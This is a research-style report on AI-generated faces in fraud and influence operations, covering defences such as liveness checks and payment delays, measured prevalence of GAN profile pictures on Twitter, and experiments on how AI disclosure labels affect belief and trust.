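The better face brings in about as many replies as 77,000 extra messages would. A second million messages might get fewer replies than the first, because the recipients are less promising or spam filters stop more of the messages. Even at half the reply rate, they would bring in 2,500 replies, more than six times the gain from the better face.

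The example is generous to the face, because a higher rating is not a higher reply rate. Someone may find a face slightly more trustworthy and still ignore every message from strangers. A higher reply rate may not bring in more money either, since

number of victims = contacts × reply rate × share of repliers who pay

and the additional repliers may be warier than the rest.

Until recently, a fraudster could use only as many replies as there were people to answer them. At the dating app case's rate of 94 messages per conversation, 5,000 conversations would take 470,000 messages in two weeks. A worker who wrote 500 messages a day would write 7,000 in that time, so the fraudster would need about 67 workers. The FBI says that many investment scams rely on the forced labour of trafficked people. A language model can do most of the writing, and the FBI warns that scammers already use AI to generate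 thousands of varied conversations quickly.

Image generators remove a smaller obstacle, the need to find new pictures that can't be traced. This would help a large operation even if people trusted AI-generated faces no more than photographs. Fraudsters also get the trust advantage at no extra cost, but judging by these figures, it seems to matter less than the supply of pictures.

### Checking that a live person is there

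Several defences work without anyone judging whether a face looks real. In a liveness check, the user turns their head or follows on-screen instructions so that software can establish that a living person is in front of the camera. This should stop a fraudster who has only a still picture. The check is more useful if software also compares the live face with the photo on an identity document, because otherwise any accomplice can pass.

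The cases above show ways around it. The Dubai prince scam used face-swapping to animate a false face, and the dating app studio hired people for its video calls. These cases don't show how often a good liveness check defeats such workarounds, because failed attempts rarely become public.

Advice for interviewers has the same gap. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* quotes the FBI's suggestion that applicants wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt AI-generated video. Better software could make that test useless. The FBI also suggests comparing images from the interview with the person who later turns up to meetings. That check should remain useful for longer because it catches human stand-ins as well as generated faces.

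Interviewing applicants in person stops them from using generated video, but they can still send an accomplice. On 31 July 2026, agencies from 11 countries issued a joint warning about North Korean IT workers. According to the security company Pindrop, the warning lists in-person interviews as a stronger form of verification but says that stand-ins may attend those too. Pindrop concludes that employers should keep checking identity after hiring, but it sells technology for this purpose, and the governments did not prescribe continuous checks.

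### Documents and call-backs

A picture of an ID is weak evidence of identity when forgeries are sold by the thousand. Checking the ID against the issuing authority's records is stronger, but it cannot expose someone using a willing accomplice's real identity. Holland & Knight warns that false documents and US-based helpers can also undermine Form I-9, which American employers use to record that they have checked a new worker's right to work.

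In a call-back, the recipient of a request contacts the supposed sender through a number found independently. This would have been a good defence in the Arup case, because the executives were real and could have denied making the request. It is harder to use against an invented person, because the only number for that person comes from the fraudster and will reach the fraudster or an accomplice. The target has to contact somebody else, such as a former employer or a licensing body, using details that the stranger did not supply.

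### Payment delays and account history

A payment delay gives the target time to reconsider and the bank time to investigate, whether the fraudster used an invented face, a stolen photograph or no picture. The best evidence that late intervention can help comes from the FBI's Operation Level Up, which warns people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams. By the FBI's own estimate, the operation has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. This evidence concerns warnings to victims, not delays by banks.

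Delays also leave a large gap, because a bank can hold a customer's transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange but has no control over coins the customer already owns. Complaints involving cryptocurrency account for about $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. In *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission offers a simpler rule: never send cryptocurrency or other assets to people you have met only online or by phone. Anyone can follow this rule without judging a picture, although someone in love with the person asking may not want to.

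An account's history provides other clues. A profile created last week warrants more caution than one with ten years of ordinary activity, but fraudsters can let accounts age or take over old ones. Links between accounts are harder to hide. Skadden mentions phone numbers and email addresses that recur across applications, and addresses that do not match the applicant's documents. Such signals are useless when the fraudster owns the platform, as in the dating app case, where the operator could invent any activity.

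### Who bears the false alarms

Each of these checks also catches honest people. Liveness software may reject someone with an old phone or a disability that makes the required movements difficult. Document checks are hardest on people who have recently moved country or changed their name. Account-age rules count against every genuine new user. Remote workers who use a private network for security may look as if they are hiding their location.

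The organisation that sets the rule often suffers little of this harm. An employer who rejects an honest applicant can usually hire someone else, while the applicant loses a job and may never learn why. A payment delay spreads the harm more evenly, because thousands of customers wait a few hours and nobody loses an account. Even that wait can be expensive for someone with an urgent bill.

The number of honest users wrongly rejected depends on when a company makes the check. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 honest users and its liveness check wrongly rejects 1% of them. Checking everyone at registration would turn away 10,000 people. Checking only the 20,000 who try to send a large sum to a new contact would turn away 200. The narrower rule can fail if the fraudster has already moved the conversation elsewhere, as investment scammers usually do. The payment then doesn't pass through the dating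 site or social network, so the bank or cryptocurrency exchange that handles the money has to make the check.

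## Invented faces in influence operations

In an influence operation, people coordinate to sway public debate while hiding who they are or whom they work for. A romance scammer can manage with one convincing invented person, but the people running an influence operation may need hundreds or thousands, because they often want to make one group's message look like the opinion of many unconnected people.

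### What a profile picture does for a network

Different profile pictures make false accounts look like separate people. Readers and moderators would soon notice a hundred accounts praising the same politician if they all had the same picture or none at all. Operators often copied photographs of real people, but a reverse image search could expose the copies. The Next Web (2020) describes a network of 155 Facebook accounts in which the research company Graphika found that some accounts used stolen photographs, while others used GAN faces to avoid such searches.

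The slightly higher trust ratings of AI-generated faces probably matter less in influence operations than in fraud. Many false accounts only like or repost other people's messages, and readers see these accounts' pictures only as thumbnails, if at all.

### From the first takedowns to LinkedIn

In December 2019 Facebook removed a network that promoted Donald Trump and had spent more than $9 million on advertisements. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) reports that it comprised over 900 accounts, pages and groups. DFRLab (2019), a research unit of the Atlantic Council, examined part of the network with Graphika. The two teams found AI-generated faces on dozens of accounts, the first large-scale use they knew of. They also had plenty of other evidence. Operators had created some accounts within minutes of each other, software did some of the posting,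 and people in Vietnam helped to run many of the groups about US politics. Other false accounts used pictures from elsewhere online, some of which did not match the supposed person's sex.

The editors of PeaceData, a fake news outlet that a Russian troll farm promoted in 2020, had names and portraits. Graphika examined six of the portraits and concluded that a GAN had made all six, according to The Next Web. The operation had only 13 Facebook accounts and two pages.

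A network in Argentina used AI-generated faces to make political content look popular. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* (2021) reports that a large share of the network's accounts had GAN portraits. The accounts mainly amplified posts about the politician Sergio Berni and liked pages linked to Kirchnerism, an Argentine political movement.

The largest early find of profiles with AI-generated faces was mostly commercial. Renée DiResta, then a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, received a sales message on LinkedIn from a "Keenan Ramsey" who wore only one earring and whose eyes were exactly in the middle of the picture. Within a few weeks, DiResta and her colleague Josh Goldstein had found more than 1,000 similar profiles. NPR's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake* (2022) reports that many of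 them sent sales pitches, and that a real salesperson took over when somebody replied. Using many profiles let companies avoid LinkedIn's message limits without hiring more staff. One marketing firm offered customers an AI-generated "avatar" for $300 a month.

The LinkedIn profiles listed more than 70 businesses as employers, and several of these told NPR that they had hired outside marketers and had not authorised the pictures. NPR found no illegal activity, although LinkedIn's rules forbid such profiles. A large set of accounts with invented faces is therefore not enough evidence of a political campaign. NPR also ran a simple check that did not depend on the faces, asking 28 universities about 57 of the supposed graduates. None of the 21 universities that replied had any record of them.

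### Why eye positions gave GAN portraits away

DiResta noticed the centred eyes because she had seen many such faces. StyleGAN2 was trained on the FFHQ photographs, which software had cropped and rotated so that the eyes, nose and mouth were in nearly the same places, and the generator learned to put them there. A single portrait with centred eyes is weak evidence, since a real photograph can have them by chance. But if an investigator lays a dozen GAN portraits on top of one another, the eyes coincide while the hair and backgrounds blur.

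Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, turned this pattern into a measurement. They scaled each picture's width and height to 1, located the eyes with software and calculated

G = (left eye's distance from its usual GAN position + right eye's distance from its usual GAN position) / (2√2)

The divisor keeps G between 0 and 1. The researchers treated any picture with a G below 0.02 as a candidate. In a 400-by-400-pixel profile picture, this means the eyes are, on average, within about 11 pixels of the usual GAN positions. The rule caught 99.4% of 1,420 Twitter accounts the researchers had already identified as using GAN faces.

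They then applied it to 254,275 users whose tweets appeared in a random 1% sample on 1 June 2023. It picked out 1,181 pictures, most of them genuine photographs that happened to fit. Two of the researchers inspected every candidate and agreed that 54 were highly likely to be GAN faces and 113 were at least likely to be, or 0.021% to 0.044% of the users. From an earlier count of about 40 million people tweeting in a day, they estimated that between 8,537 and 17,864 accounts with GAN faces were active daily.

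### A larger count with a classifier

Ricker and colleagues collected 14,989,385 profile pictures from Twitter's 1% sample between 7 and 15 March 2023. They could not use existing classifiers, because Twitter shrinks and compresses pictures. One classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on untouched images but only 0.73 after Twitter had processed them. (AUC, also called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.) They therefore uploaded 10,000 faces from This Person Does Not Exist and 10,000 real ones to Twitter, downloaded them again and trained a classifier on most of the downloaded pictures. They also trained it on the profile pictures of accounts with very large followings, which were unlikely to be fake.

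A first program discarded the 57% of pictures that didn't contain a large enough face. The classifier then flagged 7,723 of the rest, or 0.052% of the whole collection.

| | Yang and colleagues | Ricker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of sample | 1 June 2023 | 7–15 March 2023 |
| Accounts examined | 254,275 | 14,989,385 |
| Method | Eye positions, then human inspection | Face filter, then a classifier |
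| AI-generated faces | 54 to 113 | 7,723 |
| Share | 0.021% to 0.044% | 0.052% |

With targets this rare, most classifiers would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Ricker and colleagues estimate that only 1.4% of their flags were wrong, which implies about one mistake for every 140,000 real pictures. They achieved this by looking for the output of a single generator and requiring a score of almost 0.99. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because they based it on 1,000 high-scoring pictures they labelled by hand and left out the 90 they were unsure about, which were probably the hardest cases.

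The two estimates are close, considering how different the methods were. They differ partly because Ricker and colleagues excluded accounts without a profile picture. Their figure also depends heavily on a single spam network, to which they traced 1,996 of the 7,723 accounts, all with exactly 106 followers. Without those accounts, the share would have been about 0.038%, so a sample from another month could have given a noticeably different result.

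### Why the true number is probably higher

Both teams searched for faces from one family of generators, which places the eyes in fixed positions. Diffusion models do not, and Ricker and colleagues trained their classifier only on StyleGAN2 output. They argued that This Person Does Not Exist was the most likely source in 2023, because other generators cost money, took time or required technical skill. That argument is much weaker now that anyone can request a portrait from a chatbot.

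Cropping or tilting a GAN face can also make the eye test miss it. Ricker and colleagues found 440 such faces in their collection. Yang and colleagues counted a picture only when both inspectors agreed it was fake, so they will have excluded some convincing fakes.

The sampling missed every account that did not tweet while the researchers were collecting data. Operators may keep accounts idle for months so that they look established when needed. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that the company thinks someone was storing for this purpose. A sample of recent posts would miss such accounts, whatever profile pictures they use.

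No comparable published estimate seems to cover diffusion faces. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of research on deceptive campaigns, still cites the two counts from 2024. Repeating those counts would be difficult because Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, shortly after both teams took their samples. The survey also cites a study that found fake profile images in more than 60 of the influence operations Twitter had documented. This suggests the practice was common among operators, but it does not show how many accounts used such images.

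### What the accounts did

Most of the accounts that Ricker and colleagues found were new, obscure or short-lived. More than half were created in 2023, compared with 6% of accounts with other pictures. They had a median of 60 followers, compared with 165 for the others. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of them, but only 5% of a comparison group.

Much of their activity was spam. The network with 106 followers per account posted strings of unrelated English words with links and a Chinese hashtag meaning "This is really useful". Many of its accounts had German-sounding usernames, a Saudi location and an Arabic display name advertising a discount code. Another 932 accounts tweeted in Turkish, almost entirely about pornography and escort services.

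These operators reused generated faces instead of making a new one for each account, evidently because it was more convenient. About 99% of the accounts in the English-language part of the spam network shared a profile picture with another account, as did 47% of the Turkish ones. Investigators could therefore connect these accounts by looking for repeated pictures, as they had done with stolen photographs.

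Politics was more prominent among the accounts that were still active in early 2024. Of 1,000 that the researchers visited, 36% mainly discussed politics and 33% finance, especially cryptocurrency. Anonymous people with strong opinions may also use invented faces, so the 36% cannot all be attributed to influence operations.

Yang and colleagues collected 1,420 accounts, of which 1,066 reposted messages from the same few sources, most often Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr., Fox News, the official account of the US president (then Joe Biden) and a distributor of Japanese cartoons. The researchers could not work out the motive. Another 246 accounts replied to people with forged screenshots of Musk's tweets that led to scam websites, and 67 used ChatGPT to write their posts. Some of those 67 posted telltale phrases such as "as an AI language model". The reposting accounts averaged only ten followers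 each, so they could have reached hardly anyone directly and could only have mattered by making other people's posts look more popular.

### What recent threat reports describe

Since 2024, invented faces have appeared as part of larger automated operations, and official descriptions often do not distinguish them from the other parts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts belonging to an "AI-enhanced" Russian bot farm. "AI-enhanced" can refer to written posts or automation as well as pictures, so the 968 accounts may not all have used invented faces.

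Meta removed 157 Facebook accounts and 17 Instagram accounts run by a network from China that targeted Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan (Meta, 2025). Some of the accounts had profile photos that were probably AI-generated. The operators posed as locals in each country and ran an "account farm" to create more fake accounts. The Decoder reports that, in a campaign OpenAI named "Uncle Spam", Chinese operators used AI-generated portraits for accounts posing as American military veterans. The accounts argued both sides of US political disputes, including trade policy.

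By 2026, operators in Iran and China were using AI agents to create accounts, write posts and coordinate activity with little human help, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. A portrait is one of the easier things for such a system to produce.

Several other recent operations have relied on real people. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had stopped a Russian group that ran a fake Latin American think tank. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the group used people who did not know they were helping a Russian operation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes another Russia-linked institute, which listed real experts who had never agreed to take part. An invented expert has no existing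 reputation, and a reader who looks up the name will find only what the operators have planted.

### How many people these operations reached

Takedown reports usually give the number of accounts, which measures the operators' effort. DiResta warns against treating effort as evidence of impact in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026). Her example is six networks from China and Iran that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. They produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, but real Americans still dominated the conversations that the networks tried to join.

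A campaign can also be much smaller than the network behind it. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, the subject that attracted attention.

Meta removed the 2025 Chinese network before it built a genuine audience. The Council on Foreign Relations says the false institute's posts reached few people. Operations that stay hidden may do better than those investigators catch, so these cases do not show that influence operations generally fail.

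One recent network did reach a large audience, but it used stolen faces rather than invented ones. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took videos of real influencers, added AI voices and redrew the speakers' lips to match new scripts. Most of the videos were about Canada, and many concerned its trade war with the United States. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the network posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays, about 6,900 each on average. A fabricated story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump accounted for 5.1 million of those plays.

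These are likeness deepfakes, and two differences from still portraits could explain their reach. A recommendation system can show a video to people who have never heard of the account, and a practised presenter holds attention better than a silent thumbnail. Investigators who placed one altered video beside the original found that the hair and eyes matched closely while the mouth did not, which is evidence of the theft. Play counts are only a rough measure of audience size, though, since one person can watch many times and automated accounts can add views.

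### Whether the faces made a difference

These figures do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the opinions of people who saw the messages with those of similar people who did not. OpenAI does not claim that the Chinese campaign against American data centres, which it described in June 2026, shifted public opinion. It considers the campaign important because the operators were testing messages about AI infrastructure. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on opinion as an open question.

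Attributing an effect to the faces would require comparing accounts that differ only in their pictures, and none of the published cases includes such a comparison. The 2019 network used stolen pictures as well as generated ones, and it spent millions of dollars on advertisements. The Argentine accounts could probably have produced the same number of likes with photographs of pets, at least until a moderator reviewed them. The faces had a clearer purpose in PeaceData, where portraits of the editors may have helped a new outlet look staffed, but that operation was very small.

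An Iranian operation from 2025 and 2026 shows how much an invented person can achieve by means other than a face. Mina (2026) recounts in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that its operators created seven Western freelance journalists and placed almost 100 articles in more than a dozen outlets. They asked ChatGPT to revise drafts to suit each publication's guidelines and to write the emails to editors. Some of the journalists had profiles on several social networks, which an editor might have taken as confirmation that they existed. But the publisher of one Florida newspaper printed a column because he found it thoughtful and it came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied him with articles for years. He did not check the author's identity. He trusted the supplier, so a better or worse portrait would probably not have changed his decision.

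The closest experimental evidence comes from a study of LinkedIn profiles. Jaron Mink and colleagues showed 286 participants three profiles each, two of which contained an AI-generated picture or text, according to New Scientist's *People Are Bad at Spotting Fake LinkedIn Profiles Generated by AI* (2022). Ricker and colleagues report that participants were likely to accept connection requests from such profiles, and that even those who had been told about fake accounts accepted 43% of the time. A generated face evidently does not greatly hinder making contact. Establishing whether it helps would require the acceptance rate for the same profile with a real photograph. Accepting a request is also a much smaller step than adopting the sender's political views.

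### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. The false claims raised support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not lower participants' general trust in the media. The experiments predate the best current video generators, so false claims about video may now work better.

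General warnings about fakes may reduce trust more broadly. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow report two experiments in which warnings did not help people identify manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that the videos they watched, including real ones, were fake. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Similarly, in the experiment by Tucciarelli and colleagues, people told about artificial faces became less willing to follow advice from faces in general.

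Geissler and colleagues' lessons on AI images did not make people more sceptical of real ones, so the harm is not inevitable. The lessons taught participants what to look for, whereas a bare warning gives people a reason to be suspicious but no way to tell which images deserve it.

Schiff, Ternovski, Clayton and their colleagues studied news stories and videos, so their results apply to profile pictures only by analogy. The equivalent lie would be to dismiss genuine critics as bots with invented faces. For example, a company could cite the 200 Chinese accounts on X to discredit residents who complain about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills. A resident with few followers and little online history may struggle to prove they are real. GAN faces were so rare in the 2023 samples that anyone suspicious of profile pictures in general would mostly have suspected real people.

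Investigators can reduce this risk by naming particular accounts and publishing the evidence against them. DiResta says Twitter and other platforms used to give outside researchers data on the networks they removed, so the researchers could check who was probably responsible, what the accounts had done and whether anyone had paid attention. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024. These analyses give readers a reason to distrust specific accounts, and can also reassure them when a campaign with thousands of fake accounts reached very few people.

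## What labels do to belief and trust

Adding a disclosure label takes less time than having investigators publish evidence against particular accounts. The platform puts a short notice beside a picture and leaves viewers to draw their own conclusions.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of label. Process-based labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how a picture was made. Harm-based labels, such as "Misleading", warn that the picture may deceive.

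When a post carries a harm-based label, somebody has already judged it, so viewers mainly need to decide whether to believe that judgment. A process-based label leaves viewers to work out for themselves whether the use of AI matters. It usually does for a news picture, because a generated image of an arrest is no evidence that the arrest happened. For a profile picture, it depends on what the account holder claims. An invented face is a bad sign when a supposed surgeon is asking for money, but not when someone openly writes under a pseudonym.

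Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts are deceptive, and that 20 of the deceptive accounts and 99 of the honest ones use AI-generated faces. If the platform labels every such face, a labelled account has about a 17% chance of being deceptive, compared with 1% for accounts in general. The label is a good reason for caution, but a viewer who assumed that every labelled account was deceptive would be wrong about five times in six.

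### Labels on faces

Liefooghe, Oliveira and Leisten (2023), in *Are natural faces merely labelled as artificial trusted less?*, showed people photographs of real faces and described some as artificial. Across five experiments, the 867 participants rated the faces labelled artificial as less trustworthy. Every face was real, so only the label can explain the difference. This difference did not depend on how attractive or trustworthy the faces looked, and attempts to change participants' attitudes to AI did not alter it.

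In the fifth experiment, each participant saw only one kind of label, and the difference in trust disappeared. Labelling a face as artificial apparently lowered trust only when participants could compare it with faces labelled real. The preprint, *Faces Merely Labelled as Artificial are Trusted Less*, covered three experiments with 399 people, and its title overstates the final results.

Two other experiments fit this explanation. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues of Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Participants distrusted the profiles described as AI-written only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. In the study by Long and colleagues, where each participant read only one kind of caption, disclosure of AI use lowered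 ratings of the picture's quality but not, on average, trust in the person. Participants who said they knew little about AI rated the labelled people lower, while those who said they knew more rated them higher.

On a social network, labelled and unlabelled profiles appear side by side, so users would often make the comparison that lowered trust in Liefooghe and colleagues' experiments. But the comparison faces in those experiments were labelled as real, whereas most profile pictures have no label.

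Mitrevska and colleagues studied whether labels also affect how people look at a face. They recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they viewed AI-generated and real faces. Each face was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

Brain responses were practically the same whether or not a face was actually AI-generated. Correctly labelled faces produced a slightly larger early response than unlabelled ones, by 0.19 microvolts. Wrongly labelled faces produced a slightly larger response at a later stage associated with re-evaluation, by 0.17 microvolts. Both results are only suggestive, because the 95% credible intervals (−0.03 to 0.40 and −0.02 to 0.36) include zero.

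The eye-movement results were clearer. With a label, participants' eyes paused about 4% more often on AI-generated faces, and each pause was about 5% shorter, so total viewing time hardly changed. The label was in the corner of the picture, so some of the extra pauses may have been on the label itself.

The researchers conclude that the faces gave viewers no reliable cue to their origin, but the way they chose the faces is evidence against this. In a preliminary study, 169 people rated 320 faces from Stable Diffusion, and the researchers selected the 82 that raters consistently thought looked artificial. Also, viewers can notice a conflict between a label and a face only if something about the face suggests its origin. The results may therefore not apply to the more convincing faces a fraudster would choose. The experiment also did not measure trust.

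An earlier study by Eiserbeck and colleagues, summarised by Mitrevska and colleagues, used only real photographs but described some as AI-generated. When participants believed a smiling face was AI-generated, most of their usual early emotional response to it disappeared, but their response to angry faces did not change. This could matter for profile pictures, since many show people smiling.

### How the wording changes the effect

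The largest comparison of label wordings used news images instead of faces. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023, with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or otherwise interact with it, did unrelated tasks, and then rated their belief in its main claim.

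The table shows how much eight of the nine labels lowered belief, in standard deviations, compared with the same posts without a label. The ninth label, "Artificial", was tested in the first experiment and also lowered belief. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1 | −0.14 |
| False | 1 | −0.23 |
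| Manipulated | 1 | −0.27 |
| Altered | 2 | about −0.17 |
| Misleading | 2 | about −0.21 |
| AI-generated | 2 | about −0.23 |
| Altered and misleading | 2 | −0.28 |
| AI-generated and misleading | 2 | −0.34 |

These effects are modest. If belief followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of unlabelled viewers to the 44th, and a fall of 0.34 would move them to the 37th. Combining the two kinds of label had the largest effect, though it was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

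The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, although in the first experiment the "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False" labels all reduced sharing and liking. A viewer may therefore doubt a picture and still share it. If the same is true of profiles, someone could doubt a stranger's photograph and still answer their message.

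On average, participants also rated every label as at least somewhat helpful for judging whether the content was true or false, even labels that described only how the picture was made. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI, but took "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead. Those last two labels would be unfair to a person who uses an invented portrait openly.

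Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no difference between label wordings. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label by 0.28. But the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned that AI had generated the media, so the experiment compared a label about how the media was made with one that also called it misleading.

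Part of the penalty comes from what people think the label means. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers assumed AI had written the whole article without supervision. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, though the effect was a third as large as that of labelling them false. Altay and Gilardi warn that this may not hold for images. But viewers could make a similar mistake with portraits if they take "AI" on a retouched photograph to mean that the person does not exist.

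### When viewers treat "AI" as "false"

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so any loss of belief was an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also included true claims and real photographs. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw posts with some labels wrong or missing.

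Participants in the two groups with labels correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% in the group without labels. But they were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Labels are meant to protect people from misinformation, but overall the groups that saw them were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures this ability, averaged 0.41, compared with 0.47 in the group without labels, a small and barely significant difference (p = 0.046).

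When some AI images lacked labels, participants were more likely to believe the false claims that accompanied those images. They seem to have treated a label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar problem in two experiments with 11,044 participants, where labels on AI images made people less willing to believe and share political news posts even when the claims were true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made accurate science posts less credible and false ones more credible. The increase for false posts conflicts with the larger experiments, so it needs repeating.

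Other researchers found that labels changed beliefs about where content came from, but little else. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, report that labels on political images made people think humans had less part in creating them, but did not affect how true the images seemed or whether people intended to engage with them. *From AI labels to trust* reports that a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested written messages on 1,601 Americans and found that the labeled messages were no less persuasive.

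One possible explanation is that a label matters most when the picture is the evidence. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, but a generated picture of an event doesn't show that the event happened. A profile picture is mainly evidence that the account holder exists and looks a certain way, so a label on it might make viewers doubt the person but not what the person writes. None of these experiments tested this.

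### What happens to unlabelled pictures

In a 2020 study, Pennycook and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines and found that readers then believed the unmarked ones slightly more. They called this the implied truth effect. Labeling AI-generated images could likewise make people more likely to believe the ones a platform misses.

In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how labels affect belief among 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the pictured events had happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images.

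Labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.019. This increase equals 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). It was about a fifth the size of the decrease, compared with about a third in Pennycook and colleagues' study. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

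These averages allow a rough estimate of how many AI images a platform must label before the benefit outweighs the harm. If q is the share it labels, then

average change in belief in AI images = −0.092 × q + 0.019 × (1 − q)

The net change in belief is zero when q, the share of images labelled, is about 17%. If the platform labelled a third of the images, average belief would fall by about 0.018, a fifth of the reduction from labelling them all. People would still believe the unlabelled fakes more than if there were no labels. The estimate assumes that this increase stays the same however many labels people see, which nobody has established.

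Some of the extra belief is harmless because it goes to genuine photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, but only the first increase was statistically significant. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but if it is real, labels helped viewers distinguish real photographs from unlabelled AI images.

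The absence of a label on a profile should reassure people very little. In the example with 10,000 accounts, even perfect labelling would leave 80 deceptive accounts among the 9,881 without a label, mostly because fraudsters can use stolen photographs. The chance that an unlabelled account is deceptive would fall only from 1% to 0.8%.

Pennycook and colleagues largely removed the implied truth effect by marking some true headlines "Verified", and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest trying a "Human-made" label for pictures. The "Human-made" label could create a new problem on profiles, because a stolen photograph would also qualify for it.

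### Whether people notice and understand labels

A label can have these effects only if people see it. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants wrote in free-text answers that they had missed the label at first glance, even though they had only one post to look at. People scrolling through a feed would probably miss labels more often. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people in the winter of 2024–25, most said that AI labels had played no significant part in their time online, and some had never heard of them.

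About 76% of survey participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. Half of the focus group members, however, said a label would make them see the content more negatively. Many also said they would lose confidence in the labels after noticing mistakes, and one participant said a single mistake would be enough.

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues' summary, all ten led viewers to think that AI had generated or edited the content and none affected engagement, but viewers trusted some labels more than others. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also mention interviews by Ide and colleagues, in which visually impaired people struggled with labels that relied on visual cues.

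There is little evidence on how long the effects of labels last. Wittenberg and colleagues found that belief was still lower after several minutes of unrelated tasks, but they did not question participants again days later. A romance or investment fraud may continue for weeks after the target last looked at the profile.

Provenance records contain more information than a label, but viewers may misread them in the same way. Earlier researchers saw people mistake provenance indicators for warnings of misinformation, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

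LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, built a prototype feed that let people inspect how a picture was made. Creators could attach source images and prompts, explain why they had used AI, and mark the parts it had changed. Viewers could also see a creator's past disclosures and an automatic detector's result. The researchers tried it with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using posts about the US-Iran conflict.

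In one small study, viewers consulted provenance records and creators' histories when deciding what to trust. But even when they thought well of a disclosure, they did not consistently trust what the picture showed. That is sensible, because a provenance record covers only a file's history. The study shows how people use these records when they look at them, but not how often they would look, because participants knew they were there to assess posts.

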